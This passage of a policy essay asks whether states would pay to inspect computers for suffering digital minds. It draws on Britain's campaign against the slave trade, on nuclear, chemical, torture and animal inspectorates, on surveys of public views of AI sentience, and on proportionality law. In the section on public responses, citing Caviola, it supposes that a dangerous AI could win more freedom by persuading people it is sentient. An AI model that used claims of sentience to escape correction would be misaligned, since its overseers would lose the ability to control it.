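| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95 per cent, but the published total is 1.78. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that line out.

Enforcement, the first line, makes up less than 3 per cent of the total. Even the invented state would have paid that much to spare strangers. Nearly all the rest is income Britain lost by giving up the slave trade and slavery while its rivals carried on. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 15 per cent in 1850. If digital minds followed the same pattern, inspectors would be cheap, and the main cost of a regime would be the profitable business its members turned away.

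About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, most of them sailors who caught diseases while patrolling off West Africa. The campaign damaged relations with France and the United States, where many people suspected that Britain wanted to control ocean trade. It led to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853, and to a short undeclared war with Brazil in 1850.

Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it is the most expensive example they could find, and they know of no other that clearly qualifies. The campaign shows that a state can make such a sacrifice, but it gives little evidence of how often states will.

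### Why Britain kept paying

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone acted on this before the 1780s. Those who then did were mainly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. English law kept them out of universities and public offices and made them pay tithes to a church they rejected. That church owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and colonial governments in the West Indies persecuted Dissenting missionaries. Many Dissenters saw slavery abroad and aristocratic rule at home as parts of the same corruption.

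Dissenters also believed that God punished nations as well as individuals. In a 1783 pamphlet, Quakers asked whether an evil as great as the slave trade could go unpunished, and many people took the loss of the American colonies as a sign that God was punishing Britain for it. This belief gave Dissenters a selfish reason to protect strangers, as fear of judgement by later civilisations might today. Nobody can test either belief, but ministers who dismiss such fears as speculative may still have to answer to voters who hold them.

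The Dissenters were never close to a majority, but after the reform of Parliament in 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the gap between the two main parties in the elections from 1835 to 1857 ranged from 4 to 16 per cent of the vote. Governments of both parties found it safest to give the abolitionists what they wanted. Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues, but the "saints" offer nothing in return on other issues, so a party accepts their programme only if it badly needs their support or wants to look respectable by association. In 1841 the Whig government fell after 33 of its own MPs deserted it over a proposal to end the duties that favoured British sugar over foreign sugar, much of which slaves grew.

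Kaufmann and Pape conclude that few societies, if any, care enough about foreigners to make large sacrifices purely for their sake. They think a country is most likely to sacrifice a lot for a moral cause abroad as part of a movement to reform its own society. They also suggest that Britain may have persisted partly because other countries would not help, since a country acting alone can take pride in setting an example, while members of a joint effort ask whether they are doing more than their share. If so, free riding may discourage a concerned state less than the economic models predict, though one case cannot establish this.

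Later work gives conviction a larger role. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study by the economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan of votes in Parliament on ending the naval patrols. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main factor behind support for continuing the patrols, which took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak around 1850.

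This finding weakens any account in which MPs only calculated how to keep their seats, but it is compatible with much of what Kaufmann and Pape say. An MP who voted on principle could have been thinking of Africans or of England's soul. Some MPs also had other motives. In 1850 they voted 232 to 154 against a motion to end the patrols. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), an article critical of heroic accounts of the campaign, more would have supported the motion if the prime minister and foreign secretary had not threatened to resign. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn describes a motive closer to national rivalry. He says Parliament knew in 1807 that the United States was about to end slave imports and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit.

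British voters would also pay only so much to oppose slavery. Keeping out slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then equalised the sugar duties, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, nearly as many as at the peak of the trade in the 1780s. Britain was funding naval patrols against slave ships while its consumers bought sugar that sustained the trade. A country would similarly undermine its own policy if it banned the abuse of digital minds at home but bought cheap services that relied on it abroad.

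### What the patrols achieved

The historian Niall Ferguson wrote that if the British wished to abolish the slave trade, "they simply sent the navy". *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes this, citing an estimate by the naval historian Christopher Lloyd that the patrols stopped only about 10 per cent of the traffic. Gwee and Tan's figures seem consistent with that estimate. They count about 1,600 ships captured and 150,000 people freed over the whole campaign, whereas slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone.

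Slave traders treated these losses as a business expense. They used fast ships to outrun the navy and old ones as decoys, formed an association to spread the losses, and insured themselves against capture. The abolitionist MP Thomas Fowell Buxton quoted a customs officers' rule that nobody can suppress an illegal trade whose profits exceed 30 per cent. Partial enforcement did not deter traders who could replace a lost ship from the next voyage's profits, though it may deter a company that fears losing its licence.

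A decision by Brazil ended the largest remaining slave trade. Brazil had made the trade a crime in 1831 under a treaty with Britain, but the law had no effect and imports grew. In 1849 the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, sent more warships to the Brazilian coast, and by June 1850 they were entering harbours and burning slave ships. On 11 July the emperor's Council of State concluded that a long conflict with Britain would be a disaster, and by 1853 the trade had almost disappeared. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that British force could work in 1850 only because Brazil by then had a government strong enough to enforce its own law, unlike in the violent 1830s.

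Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. Their figure is higher than Lloyd's 10 per cent because it includes the bans that Brazil and Cuba eventually enforced under British pressure. Outsiders could seize some ships, but only the government of the country that received the slaves could close the market. Similarly, outsiders might find a few of the servers in a country that tolerated simulated suffering, but they would still need its government to deal with the rest.

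### Searching ships in wartime

Britain was at war with Napoleon when it banned its own slave trade, and a country at war may stop and search enemy and neutral ships. Britain used this right against enemy slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape think the captures up to 1814 need no moral explanation, because Britain was at war with nearly all the slave-trading nations and would have attacked their shipping anyway.

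A prize court at Freetown, the British settlement in West Africa, ruled on whether captors could lawfully keep the ships from these captures, and it went further than the war required. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman 2006), based on the court's letters and records, describes how its chief judge, the abolitionist Robert Thorpe, justified this. He reasoned that slavery was contrary to natural law, so a slave ship of any nation could be seized unless a treaty with Britain expressly allowed its trade. Only Portugal had such a treaty. Helfman reports that the court condemned more than 200 Spanish ships, although that number comes from an agent of the Spanish owners, who wanted compensation. Spain was by then relying on British troops to drive out Napoleon's army, which may be why the British government did not stop Thorpe sooner.

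Wartime rights therefore explain only some of the captures, and the total was small compared with the trade. The court freed 1,991 people between 1807 and 1811, and officials listed more than 1,500 in 1812, about 3 per cent of the number slavers shipped in an average year over the following decades.

Britain's rewards for enforcement also corrupted it. The government offered captors a bounty of £40 for each man they freed, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child. Governors sent armed expeditions to raid distant trading posts, and Freetown's leading merchants seem to have rigged the auctions of captured ships. The law allowed the government to enlist the freed Africans as soldiers or sailors, or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. Thorpe protested that this was a new form of slavery. An inspectorate that took digital minds from their owners would likewise have custody of minds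 that could do valuable work and could not leave.

### Le Louis

After the war, the shipowners' complaints began to have consequences for the court. In October 1815 Christopher Robinson, a lawyer who advised the government on maritime cases, wrote that no English court had ever accepted a principle allowing British cruisers to seize genuinely Spanish ships for slave trading. In January of that year, Britain had paid Portugal £300,000 in compensation when Portugal agreed to give up the slave trade north of the equator. Britain paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty in which Spain promised to end its own slave trade by 1820.

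The case of a French ship, *Le Louis*, settled the legal question. The ship left Martinique in January 1816 to buy slaves, and a British vessel caught it near what is now Monrovia. The crew resisted, and eight British servicemen and three Frenchmen died in the fight, according to Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*. The court at Freetown condemned the ship, and its owners appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London.

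British officials had begun to equate slave trading with piracy, which any country may punish. The foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, argued that slave traders were enemies of humanity. The judge, Sir William Scott, opposed the slave trade and said so repeatedly, but in December 1817 he ruled against the navy. He reasoned that pirates attack indiscriminately and alarm everyone, whereas slave traders dealt only with particular countries, "without exciting the slightest apprehension in others". He held that all states have an equal right to sail the open sea, and that outside wartime none may stop another's ships. In Helfman's summary, unless the trade endangered Britain's security, Britain could not commit an injustice to prevent a suspected injustice to others.

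Scott's reasoning turns Moravcsik's distinction between harm across borders and harm at home into a rule about who may use force. The rule would apply almost unchanged to simulated suffering. A country that let its companies torment digital minds would give its neighbours no reason to feel threatened, and on Scott's view, a neighbour that broke into that country's computers to stop the torment would be the one breaking the law.

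### Treaties and mixed courts

Without a general right of search, Britain had to ask each country for permission to stop its ships. It had already begun doing so, and Spain signed a treaty in September 1817, three months before Scott's ruling. Under the treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands, each side could search the other's ships. Courts of mixed commission, with judges from both countries, tried captured ships. These courts could confiscate ships and cargo but had to hand the crews over to their own governments, and nobody could appeal. The courts sat from 1819 to 1871 in Freetown, Havana and other ports.

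The treaties left many gaps. Portugal at first allowed searches only north of the equator. France agreed to mutual search in 1831 and suspended it in 1845 after public anger over British seizures. The United States refused until 1862, so slavers flew the American flag. Under the early treaties, British patrols could not seize a ship that carried shackles but no slaves. Britain gradually persuaded other governments to accept such equipment as proof of slave trading.

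When the treaties proved too weak, Britain acted without them. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships in 1839. The following year Captain Joseph Denman blockaded a slave-trading post at Gallinas on the West African coast and freed 800 people, but in 1842 the government's lawyers withdrew their support for such raids. A slave trader sued Denman, who took six years to win the case. Other officers became much more cautious. Britain's treaty right to search Brazilian ships expired in 1845. Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, relied instead on a clause in an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading as piracy. Parliament passed an act on this basis. The government's lawyers soon doubted that the act was valid, but the navy used it in 1850.

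Wartime powers are therefore a poor basis for a humanitarian regime. Britain spent half a century after Napoleon's defeat replacing its wartime right of search, country by country, while slavers went on shipping about 50,000 people a year until 1850. A government that gained access to foreign computers during a weapons emergency could likewise lose it when the emergency ended, and with it any chance of looking for suffering minds. Helfman argues, however, that Thorpe's seizures, lawful or not, created the dispute that brought the slave-trading powers to negotiate. If so, a temporary power can help to win a permanent one. But wartime searches can also create lasting suspicion. According to History Reclaimed, a British history website, France, Spain and Portugal saw peacetime searches as a continuation of Britain's economic warfare.

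### Slaves and weapons under Article 110

The ban on slave trading eventually gained a legal basis that did not depend on British warships. Under Article 110 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship generally may not board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas unless there are reasonable grounds to suspect it of one of a short list of offences. The list includes piracy and the slave trade, but not carrying weapons of mass destruction.

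Helfman describes how, in December 2002, Spanish ships working with American intelligence stopped a North Korean vessel, the *So San*, on its way to Yemen and found fifteen Scud missiles under bags of concrete. The United States had to let the cargo go because no treaty forbade the trade. The following year it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which states cooperate to intercept such shipments. Like Britain after 1817, it then negotiated boarding agreements, beginning in 2004 with Liberia, one of the countries where many ships are registered. Under that agreement, an American captain who suspects a Liberian ship must ask Liberia for permission to board, which he may assume if he receives no reply within two hours. When Helfman wrote in 2006, none of the agreements specified what should happen to any weapons found on board.

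A captain who suspected that a foreign ship was carrying slaves had clearer authority to board it than one who suspected it was carrying nuclear warheads. Security therefore does not always provide the stronger case for intrusion. This is probably because states agree about slavery but disagree about weapons. Under international law, no state may now depart from the ban on slavery, even by treaty. Many states make, buy or sell missiles and do not want foreign navies inspecting their cargoes. If states came to agree that tormenting digital minds was wrong, inspectors looking for it could in principle have broader powers than inspectors looking for weapons.

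The precedent is a limited guide for two reasons. By 1982 the international slave trade was close to zero, so states gave up almost nothing by allowing searches for it. They would give up far more by agreeing to protect digital minds if companies were already making money from them. Ships on the high seas are also outside any state's territory, whereas nearly every computer is inside one, so foreign inspectors need that state's consent.

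### Victims who could speak

British sailors who opened a slave ship's hold could see the victims, whereas an inspector examining a computer might not be able to tell whether it held any. Few Britons doubted that the people in the hold could suffer, and defenders of the trade argued mainly about costs and property.

Enslaved people could also describe what had happened to them. In 1888 a fifteen-year-old, Khamis bin Nasseb Mahyawa, escaped from the traders who had captured him in Zanzibar and took refuge on a British warship. The British consul at Muscat wrote down his story, which survives in parliamentary papers, although the archives contain few such accounts, according to Portail Esclavage Réunion. Some former slaves joined the campaign. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, worked with British abolitionists in the 1780s and published his life story. A digital mind could also tell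 a story, but its developer could have trained it to tell that story whether or not it was true.

Slaves could also fight back. After a slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted much of the British public and helped the campaign to free the slaves. In 1850 the Brazilian Council of State feared that slaves might revolt during a war with Britain. Slave owners and their governments therefore had reason to fear the people they abused, whereas the owner of a sealed computer has no reason to fear the beings simulated inside it.

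Rescuing slaves was also simpler than rescuing digital minds would be. By 1850 about 40,000 freed slaves lived in and around Freetown. They had lost their homes and often their families, but they could farm, trade and raise children without their rescuers' help. A rescued digital mind would stop running, and perhaps stop existing, once nobody paid for the computer.

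## Present-day inspection regimes and public concern for digital minds

Britain's campaign against the slave trade was exceptionally expensive, and a government deciding today whether to protect digital minds could look instead at existing inspectorates. Some protect the states that fund them, while others protect prisoners or animals, who have no power over the people funding the inspections.

### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

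The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026, 39 per cent of the agency's operating budget. The IAEA has put its safeguards staff at about 870, including some 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites, although heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher count of inspectors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, or about 50 days each if there were 275 of them.

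The agency also relies heavily on equipment. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states and had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. Seals work because uranium stays in its container until somebody opens it, but an inspector could not use a seal on a computer to find out whether a mind inside was in pain.

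The IAEA's standard agreement covers the nuclear material that a state declares. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, often at a day's notice, and 137 states had one in force in 2024. For 75 of these, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still checking for undeclared material and activities. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states accept inspection only at selected facilities. If the countries with the most advanced chips accepted computer inspections on the same terms, inspectors would miss many of the machines best able to run digital minds.

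Inspectors can also lose access they once had. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) reported that its inspectors had not entered any of the damaged sites since the attacks and had lost track of the material there. Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the unverified material included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors at least knew how much material was missing from their checks, but nobody keeps a comparable account of digital minds, and an owner could double their number overnight by copying them.

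The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 500 staff, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. For 2026 the OPCW (2025) approved spending of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 inspections of chemical companies. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India pressed for a return to 241 inspections a year, the usual number before the Covid-19 pandemic.

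The convention also allows any member to demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state may shield unrelated secrets but may not refuse the inspectors entry. This is one of the strongest powers of entry in any arms treaty, yet as of 2025 no state had used it since the convention came into force in 1997. An accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to demand an inspection to protect digital minds in another country.

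Syria joined the convention in 2013 but did not fully declare its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors gained much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) now thinks more than 100 locations may have had some connection with the programme, and its staff have visited 20 of them since March 2025. They have interviewed experts from the programme and collected about 6,000 documents, and Syria's new authorities have handed over more than 50,000 further pages. Unlike one person simulating suffering on a server, a state programme leaves records and witnesses that can help inspectors long afterwards.

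Governments are reluctant to pay for these bodies, although the inspections protect their own countries. The IAEA's members froze its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, cutting €51 million from the original proposal. Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, writes in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* that sustained outside support is "not optional". When the OPCW approved its budget, 32 member states were behind with their contributions.

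### Inspectors for prisoners and laboratory animals

The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture protects people in prisons, police cells, psychiatric hospitals and other places they may not leave. It has 25 independent experts, who receive expenses but no salary, and a small UN secretariat. More than 90 states have joined the 2002 protocol that created it. The experts usually visit at most about ten countries a year, so an average member can expect a visit about once every nine years. Each member must also set up a national body to visit its own places of detention, and these bodies do most of the inspecting.

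The experts' legal powers are wider than those of nuclear inspectors. They may enter any place where a state holds people against their will, even one the state has not declared, and may interview detainees in private. A government may object to a visit to a particular place only temporarily and for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder there.

The UN's torture prevention inspectors have little power to enforce their rights of access. In October 2022 they suspended a visit to Australia after officials in New South Wales and Queensland kept them out of some facilities, and a few months later they cancelled the rest of it. Australia, a rich democracy that had joined the treaty voluntarily, suffered only some bad publicity. The inspectors' reports are confidential unless the government agrees to publish them or stops cooperating.

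Britain's inspectorate for laboratory animals works within one country and has stronger enforcement powers. Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, a scientist needs a licence before starting any experiment that may cause a protected animal pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. Officials weigh the expected benefit against the harm and limit how severe the procedures may be. An inspector who finds an animal suffering excessively can order staff to kill it humanely. A magistrate can issue a warrant to search unlicensed premises if there is good reason to suspect an offence. Laboratories fund the system through licence fees.

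British laboratories carried out about 2.6 million procedures on animals in 2024, and the Home Office has had around 20 inspectors in recent years, or about 130,000 procedures per inspector. European Union rules from 2010, which Britain wrote into its own law before leaving the EU, require inspectors to visit at least a third of laboratories each year. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on records, the laboratories' own vets and staff who report problems. A company with many employees could have similar safeguards for digital minds.

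Like Saad and Bradley's Access Monitor Prevent, the British system requires permission in advance. But British officials may license research that causes suffering if they expect enough benefit from it, whereas Saad and Bradley's proposal is meant to prevent suffering.

Parliament also avoided the problem of consciousness by listing the protected animals. The act covers cephalopods, such as octopuses, and all living vertebrates except humans, so an inspector never has to decide whether an octopus can suffer. Legislators could write a similar list of digital systems. It would certainly contain mistakes, but inspectors could apply it without a settled theory of consciousness.

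Such a list is open to lobbying. The American Animal Welfare Act does not cover farm animals raised for food. It also leaves out rats and mice bred for research, although they make up the great majority of mammals in laboratories. Congress wrote the exclusion of these rats and mice into law in 2002, after research organisations objected to the cost of covering them. Companies would have a similar interest in keeping the digital systems they run in the largest numbers off any list of protected minds.

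### The Biological Weapons Convention

States do not inspect in proportion to the danger they face. Biological weapons are among the greatest dangers, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and which nearly every country has joined, has no inspectors. Its support unit in Geneva had three staff until members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

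The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention had no inspectors. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible.

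Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection had some basis, because a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a small laboratory is hard to find.

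Both complaints also apply to content inspection. The American government believed that biological weapons were extremely dangerous but still thought that inspections would do more harm than good. States may therefore reject intrusive inspections even when they face a grave threat themselves, so a lack of inspectors for digital minds would not prove that governments thought those minds' suffering trivial.

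### What the figures can show

| Regime | Money | People | Inspections | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | €171.4 million for verification in 2026 | About 275 inspectors among some 870 staff | Nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025 | Mostly declared sites; more places in states with an additional protocol |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | €33.2 million for verification in 2026 | About 500 staff in the whole organisation | 210 inspections of companies planned for 2026 | Declared sites; any site if another member demands it |
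| UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | Part of the UN's regular budget | 25 unpaid experts | About ten countries a year at most | Any place of detention in member states |
| British laboratory animals | Licence fees | Around 20 inspectors | At least a third of laboratories a year | Licensed laboratories; other places with a warrant |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $1.4 million (Ord's 2020 figure) | Three or four staff, none of them inspectors | None | Nowhere |

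The two best-funded regimes protect the states that pay for them, but their funding is poor evidence of how much governments care about each purpose, because nuclear inspectors need cameras, laboratories and satellite images, while an expert on torture needs a flight, an interpreter and perhaps a doctor. The IAEA's verification budget comes to €57,000 for each of its 3,000 verifications, but most of that may pay for equipment and for staff who stay in Vienna.

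The experts on torture make few visits. Far more frequent visits would cost a tiny fraction of the IAEA's budget, but governments have chosen not to pay for them. The IAEA, by contrast, carries out more than two verifications a year for each site it visits. The comparison is somewhat unfair because national bodies also visit prisons, but those bodies belong to the governments whose conduct is in question.

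On paper, torture inspectors are allowed to enter more places than nuclear inspectors, so states have sometimes given wider powers of entry to inspectors who protect strangers. This may have been easier because torture inspectors can do little if a government turns them away. A prison also holds fewer commercial and military secrets than an enrichment plant. A data centre would hold many of both, so negotiators would probably treat it more like the plant.

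Even the larger inspection budgets are tiny beside world output. The IAEA and the OPCW together plan to spend about €205 million on verification in 2026, which is about 0.0002 per cent of annual world output, on the order of €100 trillion. The hypothetical state in the model of joining, which would give up 0.1 per cent of its income for strangers, could easily afford inspectors on that scale.

Inspection budgets leave out the burdens on those inspected. Countries that accept nuclear safeguards give up the option of building a bomb, and chemical companies spend time and money on declarations and visits. Lost business made up nearly all of Britain's cost of suppressing the slave trade. A regime for digital minds would also intrude on private computers. Any prediction of whether states would protect digital minds therefore has to consider what their citizens would give up.

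### How people may respond to AI that seems sentient

Caviola (2025) explains in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that the public could err in either direction about whether AI systems are sentient. If people treat AI systems as sentient when they are not, they may waste resources on the systems' welfare, needlessly restrict useful technology and value relationships with something that feels nothing. They may also oppose safety measures, for example because they see correcting an AI's values as brainwashing. A dangerous AI could gain more freedom by persuading people that it is sentient. If people treat sentient systems as non-sentient, billions or trillions of minds might suffer without anyone trying to help them.

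Caviola found the public mostly sceptical but expects that this could change as AI becomes more like a human companion. He also describes a future in which the scepticism persists, because people have often been slow to extend moral concern and have economic reasons not to extend it to AI. Policymakers, developers and consumers all have an incentive to deny that AI is sentient if admitting it would be expensive, and this affects what they believe.

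People might also accept that some AI systems are sentient and still grant them only limited rights, as many do with animals. They might befriend such a system without considering its welfare when they vote. They might attribute feelings to an AI that talks to them but none to an equally advanced one working in the background. People would then sympathize mainly with the systems they can see and very little with a mind in a sealed computer.

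Attachment to an AI companion may not amount to concern for its welfare. When OpenAI replaced the model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Most of those who complained were asking for something they enjoyed or relied on.

In 2024, before these complaints, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues wrote in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that virtually nobody, including political parties and ethics committees, was standing up for conscious AI. They blamed disagreement among experts, the difficulty of the subject for legislators and voters, and competition from more immediate problems. They also suggested that people discount the welfare of conscious AI twice, because such AI does not exist yet and because it may never exist. Of the futures they compared, they judged the worst to be one in which AI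 is conscious but society believes it is not.

### What surveys have found

In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues reported on a survey of American adults, with 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023 combined. One in five respondents in 2023 thought some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

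Support for prevention was much higher, with 69 per cent favouring a ban on developing sentient AI in 2023. But 63 per cent also favoured banning AI smarter than humans, so many of those who wanted to stop sentient AI may have been afraid of it. A ban that people support out of fear could still prevent simulated suffering, but a government could learn little from that support about how people would treat existing digital minds.

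Survey answers about AI sentience depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience from 1 to 100. About two-thirds chose a number above 1. Someone who chose 5 would count towards this majority but would probably answer no if asked whether any AI is sentient today.

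*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 838 Americans and 582 AI researchers about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. The median estimate of the chance that such systems would exist by 2034 was 30 per cent among the public and 25 per cent among the researchers. These figures are roughly in line with the forecasts that Caviola and Saad collected from experts.

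In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI systems that really did have experiences, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. This finding bears more directly on the suffering rationale, because doubt about machine consciousness cannot fully explain respondents' reluctance when they were asked to consider systems that had experiences. Some may have assumed that AI would suffer less than animals or could look after itself, and others may care less about it.

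### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and bring lawsuits. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in the Ohio House in September 2025 would go further, declaring AI systems non-sentient and forbidding them to marry, own property or manage a company.

These laws are weak evidence of hostility towards digital minds. Idaho's also excludes animals and the natural environment, and Utah's covers land and bodies of water. Activists elsewhere had campaigned for rivers and lakes to have legal rights, and legislators wanted to prevent this in their own states. Supporters of the Ohio bill mainly wanted to make sure that a person or company would be liable if an AI caused harm.

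The law can protect beings that are not legal persons. In Britain, for example, a scientist who experiments on a laboratory mouse without a licence commits a crime, even though the mouse cannot sue anyone. A state could likewise forbid owners to torment an AI without giving the AI any legal rights.

The Ohio bill's declaration that AI is non-sentient would do more damage than its ban on personhood. However strong the scientific evidence, an official who wanted to protect a digital mind would first have to persuade the legislature to repeal the declaration. Britain's list of protected animals also settles a question of consciousness by law, but it gives animals the benefit of the doubt.

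### From concern to accepted cost

Animal welfare shows how far people's stated concern can differ from what they will give up. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral concern expands, 49 per cent of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet only about one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan, according to Gallup polls. Many respondents evidently disliked the idea of slaughterhouses without considering that a ban would end most of the meat supply.

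Shopping habits may understate how much people care about animals. One customer who pays more for eggs from uncaged hens has almost no effect on how farmers keep them, so even someone who cares may buy the cheaper ones, whereas a law makes every shopper pay more. In 2018 nearly 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which forbids the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, including products from other states. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Most voters were thus willing to accept higher prices to protect animals, including those outside their state, when other shoppers had to pay them too.

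Ballots are therefore probably a better guide than surveys or shopping habits to the costs people will accept. A government could ask voters a similar question about digital minds, for instance by proposing to ban services that rely on mistreating them. Such a ban might well pass if it added a few per cent to the price of a monthly subscription.

California's Proposition 12 asked voters to pay a little more for food, and its inspections cover farms and distributors, not homes. Inspecting the contents of private computers would intrude on the voters themselves, so someone who would gladly pay an extra dollar a month to protect digital minds might still vote against it. Pollsters who want to know whether the public would accept such a regime should ask people whether they would let an inspector read the files on their own computers.

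## Whether preventing suffering could sustain an intrusive regime by itself

Even if most voters agreed to let an inspector read their files, a court could forbid it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, home and correspondence, and the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A government that justified its inspection regime only as a way to prevent simulated suffering would have to defend it before judges who might doubt that it protected anybody.

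### The proportionality test

Judges in human rights cases usually apply a test of proportionality. A government that interferes with a right has to satisfy them on four points:

- Legitimate aim: its purpose is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right.
- Suitability: the measure has a rational connection to that purpose.
- Necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the purpose without an unacceptable loss.
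- Balance: the good that the measure does outweighs the harm to the people whose rights it limits.

The UK Supreme Court confirmed this four-part test in July 2025, according to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025). A measure that fails any part of the test is unlawful.

UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains that suitability is usually easy to show, since the government only has to convince the court that its measure logically furthers its purpose. The post also warns that the whole test is full of value judgements, and gives the example of Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The British Treasury shut the bank out of the UK's financial markets in 2009 because it suspected the bank of helping Iran's nuclear programme. The judges agreed on the test but disagreed sharply about the result, and the majority ruled against the Treasury.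 A government can therefore lose even when it is trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

An important purpose gives a government more room. The 2025 case concerned Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman whose assets the government froze under its sanctions against Russia. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, the majority thought that a measure could serve a vital national interest fairly indirectly, whereas a less vital aim might need a more direct connection. Lord Leggatt, who dissented, called the government's account of the connection "armchair theories". Under the majority's approach, courts would probably defer to the government on inspections aimed at weapons. The government would have to show more clearly that inspections for simulated suffering worked, which would be hard without a reliable test for suffering.

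Courts also describe the balance in different ways. In the 2025 version, judges weigh the individual's rights against the general interest, so the pain of digital minds might count only as far as the community cared about it. In Lord Reed's earlier version, set out in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, they weigh how much the measure contributes to its objective against its effects on people's rights. Every mind the regime spared pain would then count towards the objective, whatever the public thought.

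### Whether the aim is legitimate

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the purposes that can justify an intrusion on privacy, including national security, the prevention of crime, and the protection of morals and of the rights of others. Preventing digital suffering could fall under the protection of morals even if a court did not count digital minds among the "others". In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that public morals can include concern for animal welfare when it upheld Belgian bans on slaughtering animals without stunning, even though the bans restricted a religious practice. A parliament could also make it a crime to torment a digital mind, and oversight could then serve the prevention of crime.

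Judges would still want some reason to think the victims exist. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that when an American government forces businesses to disclose information, it has to point to a harm that is "potentially real" and not merely hypothetical. A convincing emulation of a mouse would probably meet that standard, but a philosophical argument alone might not.

A court that accepts the aim accepts it for every kind of regime. The designs differ on the other three points, and the table gives the likely results.

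| Design | Suitability | Necessity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous content inspection of all private computers | Fails until there is a trusted test for suffering | Passes only if the government may aim to stop nearly every case | Fails |
| Licensing and audit of large computing providers | Passes | Passes | Passes for usage records and the companies' own services; probably fails if providers must break customers' encryption |
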